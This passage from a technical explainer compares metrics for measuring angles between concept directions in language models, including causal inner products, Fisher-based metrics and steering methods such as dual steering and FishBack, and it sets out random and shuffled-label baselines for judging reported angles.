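whatever the prompt. This is the causal inner product of the concept with that word pair, so a small inner product and a small side effect are the same fact. Park, Choe and Veitch also checked that the scores of separable concepts are uncorrelated over the vocabulary. Their covariance is v_W'Σ_γv_Z = γ_W'Σ_γ⁻¹γ_Z, which is the same inner product again.

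In a separate test on real activations, the unembedding direction for French⇒Spanish separated French from Spanish Wikipedia texts, while the direction for male⇒female did not. This supports the directions but not the metric, because the score h'γ_W doesn't use an inner product between readouts.

In Llama-2, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under both the dot product and Σ_γ⁻¹, but Σ_γ⁻¹ gave better results in two cases. The common⇒rare direction had large Euclidean cosines with many separable concepts and much smaller causal ones. English⇒French had low Euclidean cosines with the other language pairs, but under Σ_γ⁻¹ it overlapped with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French. We should expect some overlap, because if the words of three languages sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle, two sides that share a corner would have a cosine of 0.5 in absolute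 value.

In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected the meanings of the concepts, but the dot product did not. The two metrics can differ greatly in other models too. *Concepts Whisper* lists condition numbers from 2,600 to 284,000 for unembedding covariances computed without subtracting the mean. Even at 2,600, two directions at a right angle under one metric can be as little as 2.2 degrees apart under the other.

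Noise may account for some of the right angles. After whitening, unembedding vectors have an average squared length of d = 4,096. The male⇒female direction is the average of 11 differences between paired words. If the words in each pair were unrelated apart from this concept, that average would contain noise with a squared length of about 2 × 4,096/11 ≈ 745. As with activation directions, such noise pushes the angles between concepts towards 90 degrees.

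### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite and don't come with a list of counterfactual pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to such concepts. It uses whitened unembedding vectors g(y), for which the causal inner product is the dot product. Unembedding and steering directions coincide in these coordinates.

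They require that the steering vector for "animal" raise the odds of animal words without changing the odds between "cat" and "dog", or between mammals and birds. The vector's product with g(y) must therefore take one value for all animal words and another for all other words. A suitable choice of origin makes the second value zero. The first value, computed for a vector of length 1, then sets the length of the concept's vector.

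Once the concept vectors have defined lengths, we can add and subtract them. Let a, m and b be the vectors for animal, mammal and bird. The theory predicts that a is orthogonal to m − a and to b − m, because making the output more about animals shouldn't favour mammals over birds. The contrast between plants and animals should be orthogonal to b − m for the same reason.

The vectors m and b themselves should be similar, because both contain a. For example, a = (1, 0, 0), m = (1, 1, 0) and b = (1, 0, 1) meet all the conditions, and m and b are 60 degrees apart.

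Park and colleagues represent a category with k values by the polytope whose corners are the vectors for those values. The differences between corners span a subspace of up to k − 1 dimensions. Adding any vector in that subspace should shift probability among the category's values without changing other separable concepts.

Principal angles depend on whether a researcher uses these differences or the vectors themselves. In the example, under the same metric, a is 35.3 degrees from the plane spanned by m and b, but 90 degrees from the line along b − m.

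Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector by a form of linear discriminant analysis with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. For the nouns, they estimated the vector from 70% of the category's words and projected the remaining words onto it. The theory predicts a normalised projection of 1 for words in the category and 0 for others. The averages were close to these values. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the projections of held-out category words fell to about 0. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

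They also measured how much adding a parent contrast changes the log-odds between pairs of words.

| Parent contrast added | Change for parent pairs | Child contrast | Change for child pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

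The average effect on child pairs is small, but it varies between word pairs, as the standard deviations after ± show. A shift of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by 3.4, so adding the parent vector raises the odds of the mammal in some pairs and the reptile in others.

Across the noun hierarchy, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero with the causal inner product, but not with the dot product.

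### Nonsense categories give right angles too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces these right angles whether or not the model has learned anything. They ran Park and colleagues' code on two new sets of words, one of emotion words divided into categories such as joy and sadness, and one of nonsense categories. One nonsense category, listed in an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

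The nonsense categories showed the same orthogonality in the plots as the animal categories and formed the same kind of polytope. Joy also appeared orthogonal to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The animal categories had the same geometry even when the researchers replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one.

Golechha and colleagues explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors orthogonal and equally long. Now invent a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a subcategory "lant" that contains only a. Represent each category by the average of its tokens, which has the length that Park and colleagues' theory requires. If each token vector has length 1, then

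- the product of blegg with lant is 1/3, because only a appears in both, and
- the product of blegg with itself is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3.

Blegg is therefore orthogonal to lant − blegg, as the theory predicts for a parent and child. It is also orthogonal to a − b, the difference between two of its subcategories. The words are arbitrary, and any other grouping of the six tokens would work just as well.

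A real vocabulary has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors orthogonal. But random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.022, an angle of 88.7 degrees, so the relations still hold approximately for invented categories. The polytopes are no more surprising, because four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and four estimated vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never do.

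### The reply and the added baselines

Kiho Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness didn't use a vector for joy, only the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general. When Park estimated the vectors for joy and sadness from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, an angle of 77 degrees. That cosine is ten times the typical value for random directions, so the two vectors are related. Its positive sign fits the hierarchy theory, in which joy and sadness share the vector for emotion. Any opposition between them should appear only after subtracting that shared vector.

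Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described those added in a revised version. One baseline replaces each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the random parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference then moves far from zero, which Park takes as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't explain the original result. But this baseline would give a large cosine in any case. If the random parent's vector p and the child's vector w are unrelated and equal in length, the difference w − p contains −p, so its cosine with p is −0.71. The baseline shows that a random parent isn't contained in the child's vector, but it is only weak evidence about whether high dimension explains the original orthogonality.

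The other baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors. When parent and child used their complete word lists, the right angles remained after shuffling. Park and colleagues attribute this to set inclusion, the same mechanism as in the six-token example. They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the child's words were no longer all among the parent's. Cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, while those for the shuffled vectors fell to around −0.2. Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality reflects the meanings of the words.

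A simple calculation suggests a narrower conclusion, that sampling noise alone accounts for the −0.2. Suppose that shuffled tokens are orthogonal with squared length L, that the parent has m words, and that each vector is an average. With complete lists, the inner product of parent and child and the parent's squared length are both L/m. With 70% samples, the inner product is still L/m on average, but the parent's squared length rises to L/(0.7m) because fewer words go into the average. The cosine is then −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 if it has four times as many.

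Real categories are less sensitive to this noise because their words share a displacement that averaging doesn't remove. The baseline is good evidence that words for mammals have something in common in the unembedding matrix, but weaker evidence that the model places parents and differences at right angles.

Right angles and polytopes are therefore not evidence of learned structure. The objection doesn't affect the theorems, which only assume that suitable directions exist, and it doesn't explain the departures from orthogonality. In Gemma-2B, sibling categories such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. The leave-one-out test on Llama-2 compared word pairs with random pairs under the same metric, so whitening can't explain that result either. Small angles under Σ_γ⁻¹ are thus more informative than large ones.

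### Where small angles appear

*When Language Representations Interact* takes this approach to compare the directions for all 28 pairs of eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most directions that had no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The paper acknowledges that whitening in a high-dimensional space could produce this result, so it concentrates on the exceptions, which followed linguistic similarity. For example, the Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish texts.

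Some of the overlap could come from the words chosen, because the paper treats translations as approximate counterfactual pairs and related languages share spellings as well as grammar. Languages of one family also form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), but so do nonsense categories. Steering along the language directions shifted log-odds as expected but had only a limited effect on the generated text.

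Even real hierarchical structure doesn't have to come from the causal requirement. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a similar structure from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, the first principal components separate the broad branches of WordNet, and later components separate the finer ones. The paper finds the same pattern in large language models and concludes that hierarchical geometry doesn't require exactly orthogonal concept directions.

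### Replacing the eigenvectors with random ones

If Σ_γ⁻¹ captures meaning, its particular eigenvectors should matter. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal tested this in *Concepts Whisper* by transferring concept directions between languages in 17 models. The basic method fits a rotation from one language's vectors to the other's. The causal version also whitens the vectors, by using each language's unembedding covariance in the earlier formula for mapping between spaces. As a control, they kept the eigenvalues of each covariance but replaced its eigenvectors with random orthogonal ones.

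Across 68 combinations of models and language pairs, real whitening beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and whitening with random eigenvectors beat it 51.0% of the time. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.95), so the real eigenvectors gave no advantage in transfer.

The result is weaker evidence about angles. Neither kind of whitening did noticeably better than no whitening, so the task may not be sensitive to the metric. Acharya and colleagues also added a ridge of 0.1 to every covariance. If unembedding vectors had a length of about 1, their variances would add up to at most 1, and the ridge would reduce the condition number to 11 or less. In a model like that, whitening would have little effect with either set of eigenvectors. A more direct control would measure the angles between concepts under both the real and the randomised metric.

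### Concepts in low-variance directions

Acharya and colleagues then looked at where concepts lie relative to the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance. For each of 27 concepts, they averaged the differences between the final-layer activations for the two words in each pair. They ordered the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance and plotted the cumulative share of the concept's squared length against the cumulative share of variance. Their score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, which is negative when the concept lies mostly in low-variance directions.

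The average score was −0.28, and it was negative in all 17 models. Sparse autoencoder features and linear probes also gave negative scores. Scores for differences between unembedding vectors were positive on average, at +0.09 over 11 models.

Even random directions have negative scores, between −0.16 and −0.28, because they spread their squared length evenly over the eigenvectors, while the variance is concentrated in the first few. Concepts lay further towards the low-variance end than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMoE.

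Park, Choe and Veitch's theorem may explain the contrast between the two kinds of direction. The steering direction, v_W = Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W, is the unembedding direction γ_W with its component along each eigenvector of Σ_γ divided by the variance along that eigenvector. If Σ_γ = diag(100, 1) and γ_W = (10, 1), the unembedding direction has 99% of its squared length in the high-variance coordinate, while the steering direction is (0.1, 1) and has 99% in the low-variance coordinate.

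The causal inner product would therefore predict this contrast, even though Acharya and colleagues found no benefit from it in transfer. The contrast isn't a precise test, since many other relations between the two directions would produce it too. The linear probes don't fit this explanation well, because they are readouts but behaved like activation directions. Measuring the angle between each activation difference and Σ_γ⁻¹γ_W would test the theorem directly.

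### Using the right form for activation directions

The formula with Σ_γ⁻¹ applies to unembedding directions, which are readouts. For activation directions, the causal inner product uses Σ_γ, and v_W'Σ_γv_Z equals γ_W'Σ_γ⁻¹γ_Z. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts the causal inner product and multiplies unembedding vectors by A but activations by A^(−T).

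Papers often give the metric as Σ_γ⁻¹ without specifying what kind of vector it compares, so it is easy to use the wrong form. Suppose Σ_γ = diag(1, 1, 0.01), and two separable concepts have unembedding directions (1, 1, 0.1) and (1, 0, −0.1). Their steering directions are (1, 1, 10) and (1, 0, −10).

| Vectors compared | Metric | Angle between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding directions | Σ_γ⁻¹ | 90° |
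| Unembedding directions | I | 46.0° |
| Steering directions | Σ_γ | 90° |
| Steering directions | I | 12.7° |
| Steering directions | Σ_γ⁻¹ | 1.3° |

Using Σ_γ⁻¹ on the steering directions makes two separable concepts look almost identical. Because Σ_γ⁻¹ enlarges low-variance components, the error is worse when activation directions consist mostly of those components, as they did in most of the 17 models.

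The transfer test in *Concepts Whisper* may have used the wrong matrix. It whitens the source vectors with Σ_γ^(−1/2), which is correct for unembedding vectors, but the correct matrix for activations is Σ_γ^(1/2). If the test used the activation differences from the rest of the study, it didn't test the causal inner product as the theory defines it.

### Single tokens and the final layer

The theory needs words that are single tokens. Llama-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector, and Park, Choe and Veitch had to leave such words out. Some tokens also have more than one use. The French words "bas" and "est" are also pieces of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary", which adds noise to the language directions.

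Many concepts that matter for safety have no suitable word pairs. Golechha and colleagues point out that it isn't clear which two tokens differ only in sycophancy or truthfulness. And a word pair doesn't always identify one concept, since "king" and "queen" are also adjacent cards in a deck.

This limits the unembedding directions more than it limits the metric. A researcher can compute an activation direction for sycophancy from whole responses and measure its angle with another direction under Σ_γ. That angle would still describe how similarly the two directions change the next-token logits, but it would lack the causal justification, which relies on separable word-level concepts.

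The restriction to the final layer is harder to avoid. Park and colleagues say that their whitening works only there, and they leave the geometry of internal layers as an open question. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies intermediate layers and entities whose names span several tokens, such as the baseball player Babe Ruth, but this requires a different method.

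The residual stream uses the same coordinates at every layer, so we can also compute v'Σ_γv for a direction from a middle layer. The result does not account for the final normalisation or for how later layers respond to v. A middle-layer direction might have almost no direct effect on the logits but still change the output through later attention heads. Σ_γ would give that direction a length near zero.

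## Metrics based on how activations change the model's output

Two concepts can count as related if moving the activations along one changes the model's output in the same way as moving them along the other. An inner product that measures this has to give each displacement a length that reflects how much it changes the predicted probabilities. The calculation is simplest for the final activation, and the network's derivatives extend it to earlier layers.

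### The Fisher metric at the final layer

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new prediction p̃ is from an old prediction p. It is the average of log(p(y)/p̃(y)) over tokens y, weighted by p(y), and it is zero only when the two predictions are the same.

For a softmax, log p(y) = h'γ(y) − ψ(h), where ψ(h) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(h'γ(y)) over the vocabulary. If we add a displacement v to the final activation h, the divergence is therefore

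KL = ψ(h + v) − ψ(h) − v'E[γ],

where E is the average over tokens, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The gradient of ψ is E[γ], so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivatives of ψ form the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the same probabilities:

H = E[γγ'] − E[γ]E[γ]', so KL ≈ ½ v'Hv for small v.

H is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction. The quantity v'Hv is the variance of the logit changes that v causes, with each token weighted by its probability. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this variance as a penalty in the search for steering vectors that raise a reward without disturbing the rest of the output. The cosine between two directions under H is the correlation between their logit changes, so two directions are close if they shift probability among the likely tokens in the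 same way.

### What the causal inner product assumes about the prediction

Xu (2026) points out in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* that H becomes Σ_γ, the causal inner product for final activations, if every token is equally likely. The causal inner product is therefore the Fisher metric for a uniform prediction, which no trained model makes on ordinary text.

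H and Σ_γ differ in how they weight pairs of tokens. The quadratic form v'Hv is a sum over all pairs, where each pair contributes the squared change in its log-odds multiplied by the product of the two tokens' probabilities. Under Σ_γ, every pair has the same weight, however unlikely its tokens are.

Suppose that after "She poured the milk into the", three words are equally likely and two others have almost no chance.

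| | cup | glass | mug | moon | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit change along u | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Logit change along v | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | −3 |

If these five words were the whole vocabulary, u and v would be 34.8 degrees apart under Σ_γ but 90 degrees apart under H, because they have similar effects only on words that could not come next.

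Xu measured where the two metrics disagree in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. Xu sorted the directions of the final activation by how much the unembedding matrix amplifies them, then replaced each activation's component in the bottom 5% of directions with its average. In every model, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the prediction several times as much. A minority of texts accounted for much of that average. For most other directions, the change in the prediction per unit of logit change was within about a factor of two of the value for random directions.

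Σ_γ is thus a fair substitute for H except along its lowest-variance directions, which it underweights. This could matter for concepts, because concept displacements lay unusually far towards the low-variance end in most of the models Acharya and colleagues studied.

### Dual steering

Researchers often steer a model by adding a probe's weight vector β to an activation. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) object that β is a readout, so adding it to an activation mixes two kinds of vector. They propose dual steering, which adds β to the average unembedding vector φ(h) = E[γ] and then looks for the activation that produces the new average. A small displacement Δh changes φ by HΔh, so moving φ by a small step εβ requires solving HΔh = εβ for Δh. This is the rule for converting a readout into an activation direction, with H as the metric.

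They prove that, among all activations g with a chosen probe score β'g = c, dual steering finds the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original, if one exists. By the formula above, this means minimising ψ(g) − g'φ(h) subject to β'g = c. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero, with multiplier t, gives the dual steering rule φ(g) − φ(h) = tβ.

Steering is supposed to change the target concept, so the smallest total change is not quite the goal. The second half of the theorem therefore adds two assumptions. One is that the probe's score determines the concept's probability. The other is that the prediction factorises, so that the odds of "mother" over "father" equal the odds of "aunt" over "uncle". The KL divergence then splits into a part for the concept and a part for everything else. Because c determines the first part, minimising the total also minimises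 the side effects. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real probes and predictions may not meet these conditions.

They tested the method on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb endings and English⇒French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a network that matches images with captions. Dual and Euclidean steering both raised the probability of the target concept, but dual steering changed the other predictions less. For example, when they steered the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs with Euclidean steering, the best match partway through was a picture of a cat and a dog together, while with dual steering it switched directly from cat pictures to dog pictures.

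Euclidean steering worked better when β was a difference between mean activations. For several concepts, steering with this β caused little KL divergence in the off-target predictions, although their ranking could still shift. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of vector, because a difference between means is already a displacement.

### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

Let h now be the activation at an intermediate layer, and let J be the Jacobian of the later layers, the matrix of derivatives of the final activation with respect to h. A small displacement v at the intermediate layer changes the final activation by about Jv. Substituting Jv into the formula for the final layer gives

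KL ≈ ½ v'Gv, with G = J'HJ.

G is the pullback Fisher metric. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that G is the exact matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at zero displacement, even though the later layers are nonlinear. The second derivatives of those layers drop out because they are multiplied by the gradient of the divergence, which is zero at that point.

Since u'Gv = (Ju)'H(Jv), the angle between two directions under G is the angle under H between their effects on the final activation. We can also compare directions from different layers in the same context by multiplying each direction by its own layer's Jacobian and measuring the angle under H. This doesn't require fitting a map between the layers.

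*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) notes that if we rewrite every activation h as Ah, G becomes A^(−T)GA⁻¹. Therefore, u'Gv stays the same for every invertible A. Like Σ⁻¹, G suits activation directions, while readouts need G⁻¹.

Picozzi also checked the approximation by making small changes to activations in 11 models from six families, at three depths. Across 99 measurements, the actual KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.000.

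The same paper reports that different models share much of their output geometry. It compares the distances between each model's predictions for different texts, using the same texts for every model. The rankings of those distances had an average correlation of 0.88 between models, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. So texts with similar predicted continuations in one model tend to have them in another, but this result doesn't concern G or show that concept subspaces have similar angles across models.

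### FishBack

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses G to steer intermediate layers. It maps a probe β on the final activation back to the intermediate layer, which gives the readout q = J'β. It then moves the intermediate activation along a direction based on G⁻¹q, adding a ridge to make G invertible. To second order, moving along G⁻¹q produces the required change in the probe's score with the least change in the prediction.

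They tested three verb inflections (run⇒runs, run⇒running and run⇒ran) on GPT-2 Small, where they computed G exactly, and on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where they approximated it. They used each method to steer the model to the same concept probability, then measured the off-target KL divergence, which covers only tokens outside the concept's word pairs. The table shows each alternative's off-target divergence as a multiple of FishBack's. Each figure is a median over cases, and the figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers.

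| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five existing steering methods | 1.4 to 6.5 | 2.2 to 3.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The second row shows the effect of the metric alone, because the rest of the procedure is unchanged. The Qwen figure comes from a selected set of cases, since the Euclidean version reached only 23% to 36% of its targets, depending on the layer. Most of the advantage disappeared at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, where only 3 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant.

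FishBack's direction is chosen to keep the KL divergence small, so we should expect it to do well when judged by KL divergence. Wang and colleagues prove that no other metric can beat G as long as the second-order approximation holds. The experiments show that the advantage holds at practical step sizes, but not that two concepts at a small angle under G are related in any other way.

The study also tested a shortcut that uses the output-layer metric H at an intermediate layer and leaves out the Jacobian. In the two larger models, this caused about as much off-target change as Euclidean steering and reached at most 37% of the targets. In GPT-2 Small, it was worse than Euclidean steering at three of the four layers. Applying Σ_γ directly to middle-layer directions also leaves out the Jacobian, so it probably has the same weakness.

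### From one context to an angle

G varies with context, and angles computed from a single context can be meaningless. If only k tokens are likely, H has rank at most k − 1. With two likely tokens, the rank is 1, and any two directions that affect the prediction are at an angle of zero because they can only shift probability between those two tokens.

Wang and colleagues measured how many directions carry most of G's total weight. The median was between 18 and 131 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer, and between 3 and 6 of 4,096 in the larger models. When so few dimensions matter, random directions also look related. The spectra reported for GPT-2 Small imply that random directions are typically about 66 to 80 degrees apart, compared with about 88 degrees under the dot product.

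The remedy is to average G over many contexts before computing angles. Picozzi used a metric averaged over four reference prompts for steering. For the same change in the target behaviour, the updates disturbed the continuations of those prompts three to six times less than Euclidean updates did. One averaged metric can therefore work for several contexts, but the result doesn't show that four prompts are enough to represent others.

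Steering requires the inverse of G, which is expensive to approximate. Wang and colleagues needed the equivalent of about 280 partial forward passes for each case. Angles between activation directions need only the inner products between basis vectors:

1. Choose contexts in which both concepts could affect the output, separate from those used to find the subspaces S and T.
2. In each context, take every basis vector a of S and T and run the later layers from h + εa and h − εa, for a small ε. Subtract the second set of logits from the first and divide by 2ε.
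3. Subtract the probability-weighted mean from these logit changes, then multiply each token's value by the square root of its probability. The dot product of two such lists is the inner product of the two basis vectors under G.
4. Average the inner products over contexts and put them into the formula for principal angles in place of A'MA, B'MB and A'MB.

Comparing two 2-dimensional subspaces takes only eight partial forward passes per context. Forming H explicitly for Llama-3-8B would take about two trillion multiplications per context, based on Entesari and colleagues' operation count. The subtraction in step 2 needs at least single precision, because bfloat16 would round away most of the difference.

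The average gives more weight to contexts in which the model is uncertain. When two tokens share the probability equally, a given change in their log-odds counts about 25 times as much as when the split is 99 to 1. To weight contexts more evenly, a researcher can divide each context's inner products by the average squared length of random directions in that context.

Averaging also keeps the signs of the inner products, so positive and negative values can cancel. Suppose two directions favour the same token in half of the contexts and opposite tokens in the other half, with equally strong effects. Their averaged inner product is zero, so the angle is 90 degrees, even though they are perfectly correlated or anticorrelated in each context. A small angle under the averaged inner product means the relationship is consistent. Computing the angle separately for different kinds of text would reveal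 a relationship that varies between them, such as one that holds in medical questions but reverses in legal ones.

The averaged metric can still have low rank. If a direction in S hardly affects the output, the principal-angle calculation still rescales it to length 1, so numerical noise determines its angle. Before computing angles, researchers should therefore compare each direction's length under the averaged metric with that of random directions of the same Euclidean length. If a direction has no more effect than the random ones, it may be best to leave it out of the subspace and report the omission.

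Adding a ridge αI to the averaged metric also prevents the problem, but it pulls the angle towards the Euclidean one and makes it depend on the coordinates again. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and kept the identity as the ridge, the steering direction changed, with a median relative error of 1.23. Using a multiple of the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ as the ridge would avoid this dependence, because Σ⁻¹ changes with the coordinates in the same way as G.

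### Later tokens and larger displacements

G measures only the effect on the next token. A refusal direction might barely change the first word of a response and still determine what follows, because later tokens attend to the altered activation. To include those effects, we can sample continuations from the unsteered model and add up the KL divergence at every position. For small displacements, the metric becomes the average over continuations of

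Σₛ Jₛ'HₛJₛ,

where Jₛ is the Jacobian from h to the final activation at position s, and Hₛ is the Fisher matrix of the prediction there. The four steps above still work if we record the logits at every position.

The effect of an activation change on next-token predictions can be a good guide to its effect on the whole response. For steering at the final layer, Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of their summed next-token penalty matches the gradient of the KL divergence over the whole response, to first order in the size of the steering vectors. Picozzi's updates used the metric only at the end of each prompt, but they also reduced the disturbance over whole continuations.

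The approximation is local, but the difference between two class means can be large. In Picozzi's comparison of G-based and Euclidean steering, the measured advantage fell from 92% to 76% of the predicted advantage as the interventions grew. For large steps, the approximation may predict directions more accurately than magnitudes. In small synthetic models, Wang and colleagues found that their steering direction stayed almost parallel to the exact optimum, even at steps far larger than those for which their error bound guarantees the predicted KL divergence.

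None of these studies measured principal angles between concept subspaces. The case for using G to measure them rests on its definition and the accuracy of its KL predictions. A direct test would check whether small angles under the averaged metric predict which concepts interfere with each other when a researcher steers or deletes them.

### A metric for a single component

We may want to know whether one component of the network, such as a feed-forward layer, responds to two concepts in the same way. Let W be the matrix that the component applies to the residual stream, including the normalisation gains. Ignoring the rest of the normalisation, a displacement v in the residual stream changes the component's input by Wv, so the natural metric is M = W'W. The angle between two displacements u and v under M is the ordinary angle between Wu and Wv. This metric is the same in every context and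 can be computed without a sample of texts.

For a component that reads only the sum of two coordinates, W is the row (1, 1), and the angle between the two coordinate axes is zero under M. If the component is the unembedding matrix with its mean row subtracted, W'W is Σ_γ times the vocabulary size, so the causal inner product for final activations is also a component metric.

W'W is a poor choice for an attention head's query matrix W_Q, because it changes under the same invertible map Λ that made angles between keys arbitrary. A better metric comes from the attention weights, which are a softmax of the products q'k. The derivation of H then applies with keys in place of unembedding vectors, and gives

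M = W_Q'KW_Q,

where K is the covariance of the keys, weighted by how much attention each one receives. Λ cancels out of this expression. In models with rotary position embeddings, each key must first be rotated according to its distance from the query.

Metrics based on a single component usually have low rank. If an attention head has 128-dimensional queries and reads from a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, its query metric assigns length zero to every vector in a subspace of at least 3,968 dimensions. An angle of zero between two directions means only that they have the same effect on this head's queries, up to scale. Other components may respond to them quite differently.

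## Checking a reported angle against controls and behaviour

The question a researcher wants to answer determines both the kind of vector to extract and the metric to use.

| Question | What to extract | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Will a probe for one concept detect the other? | Probe weights | Σ, from balanced data for the target concept |
| Do the concepts' displacements overlap, relative to the spread of the activations? | Differences between class means | Σ_W⁻¹, the inverse within-class covariance |
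| Will steering one concept disturb the other? | Steering vectors or differences between class means | G, the pullback Fisher metric, averaged over contexts |
| Do two components write to the same part of the residual stream? | Columns of their output weight matrices | The dot product |
| Does one component respond to both concepts in the same way? | Differences between class means | W'W, from that component's input weights |

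At the final layer, Σ_γ is a cheaper substitute for G.

Even under the right metric, an angle of 75 degrees means little on its own. We need to compare it with the angle between unrelated concepts and the angle between two separate measurements of the same concept.

### The chance level moves with the metric

Let u and v be random vectors whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The expected value of (u'Mv)² is tr(M²), and the expected value of u'Mu is tr M. A typical squared cosine is therefore about

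tr(M²)/(tr M)².

The inverse of this ratio is the effective dimension of M. It equals d for the dot product, and k for a metric with k equal eigenvalues and zeros elsewhere. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a Euclidean cosine of 0.016, or an angle of 89 degrees. Under a metric with an effective dimension of 20, the typical cosine is 0.22, or 77 degrees. An angle of 77 degrees would therefore be strong evidence of overlap under the dot product but no evidence under the other metric.

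For random subspaces, the average squared cosine is roughly the dimension of the larger subspace divided by the effective dimension. For two planes, that is 0.0005 under the dot product and 0.1 under the other metric. For two 16-dimensional subspaces and a metric with exactly 20 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal, it is 0.8, and at least 12 of the 16 angles are zero because the subspaces must share at least 12 dimensions. The smallest angle between random subspaces also tends to be smaller than the angle between two random lines, because it is the minimum over all pairs of directions, one from each subspace. For 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 83 degrees under the dot product.

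The chance level also depends on how we draw the random vectors. Researchers estimate concept directions from activations, so they tend to point along high-variance directions even when the labels are random. With random labels, the difference between two class means has a covariance proportional to Σ, so the typical squared cosine between two such differences becomes tr((MΣ)²)/(tr MΣ)². The table assumes 4,096 dimensions, a Σ with an effective dimension of 20, and more examples than dimensions.

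| Random vectors | Metric | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | I | 0.016 |
| All directions equally likely | Σ | 0.22 |
| Class-mean differences with random labels | I | 0.22 |
| Class-mean differences with random labels | Σ⁻¹ | 0.016 |
| Least-squares readouts with random labels | Σ | 0.016 |

Meaningless labels on the same data would also produce a Euclidean cosine of 0.2 between two class-mean differences, even though 0.2 is far above the usual reference of 0.016.

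Neuroscientists already use such a baseline. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared and then made reaching movements. They took the top ten principal components from each period and measured how much of the preparatory variance the movement components captured. For comparison, they drew random sets of ten dimensions from the covariance of the recorded activity. The real overlap was smaller than the random overlap, so the large number of dimensions doesn't explain the separation. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses the same baseline, with 1,000 random subspaces.

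Elsayed and colleagues also found that a linear map predicted the movement activity from the preparatory activity. The two subspaces were nearly orthogonal, but activity in one still depended on earlier activity in the other.

### Controls for a claim of overlap

Random subspaces of the same dimensions, measured under the same M, show how much overlap comes from the metric alone. A control with shuffled labels also includes overlap that comes from the data and the estimation method. For this control, a researcher can shuffle the labels of one concept, leave the other concept alone, and recompute the first concept's subspace and anything else that uses the labels, such as Σ_W. If the concept comes from matched pairs of prompts, the researcher can instead swap the two members of randomly chosen pairs.

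Neither control detects overlap that comes from the prompts themselves. If the prompts for two concepts share words, even an untrained network could give the concepts similar subspaces. Measuring the angle in an untrained copy of the model tests for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used this kind of control for linear probes of sentiment in film reviews, training them on the language model BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. The probes on the trained model beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer.

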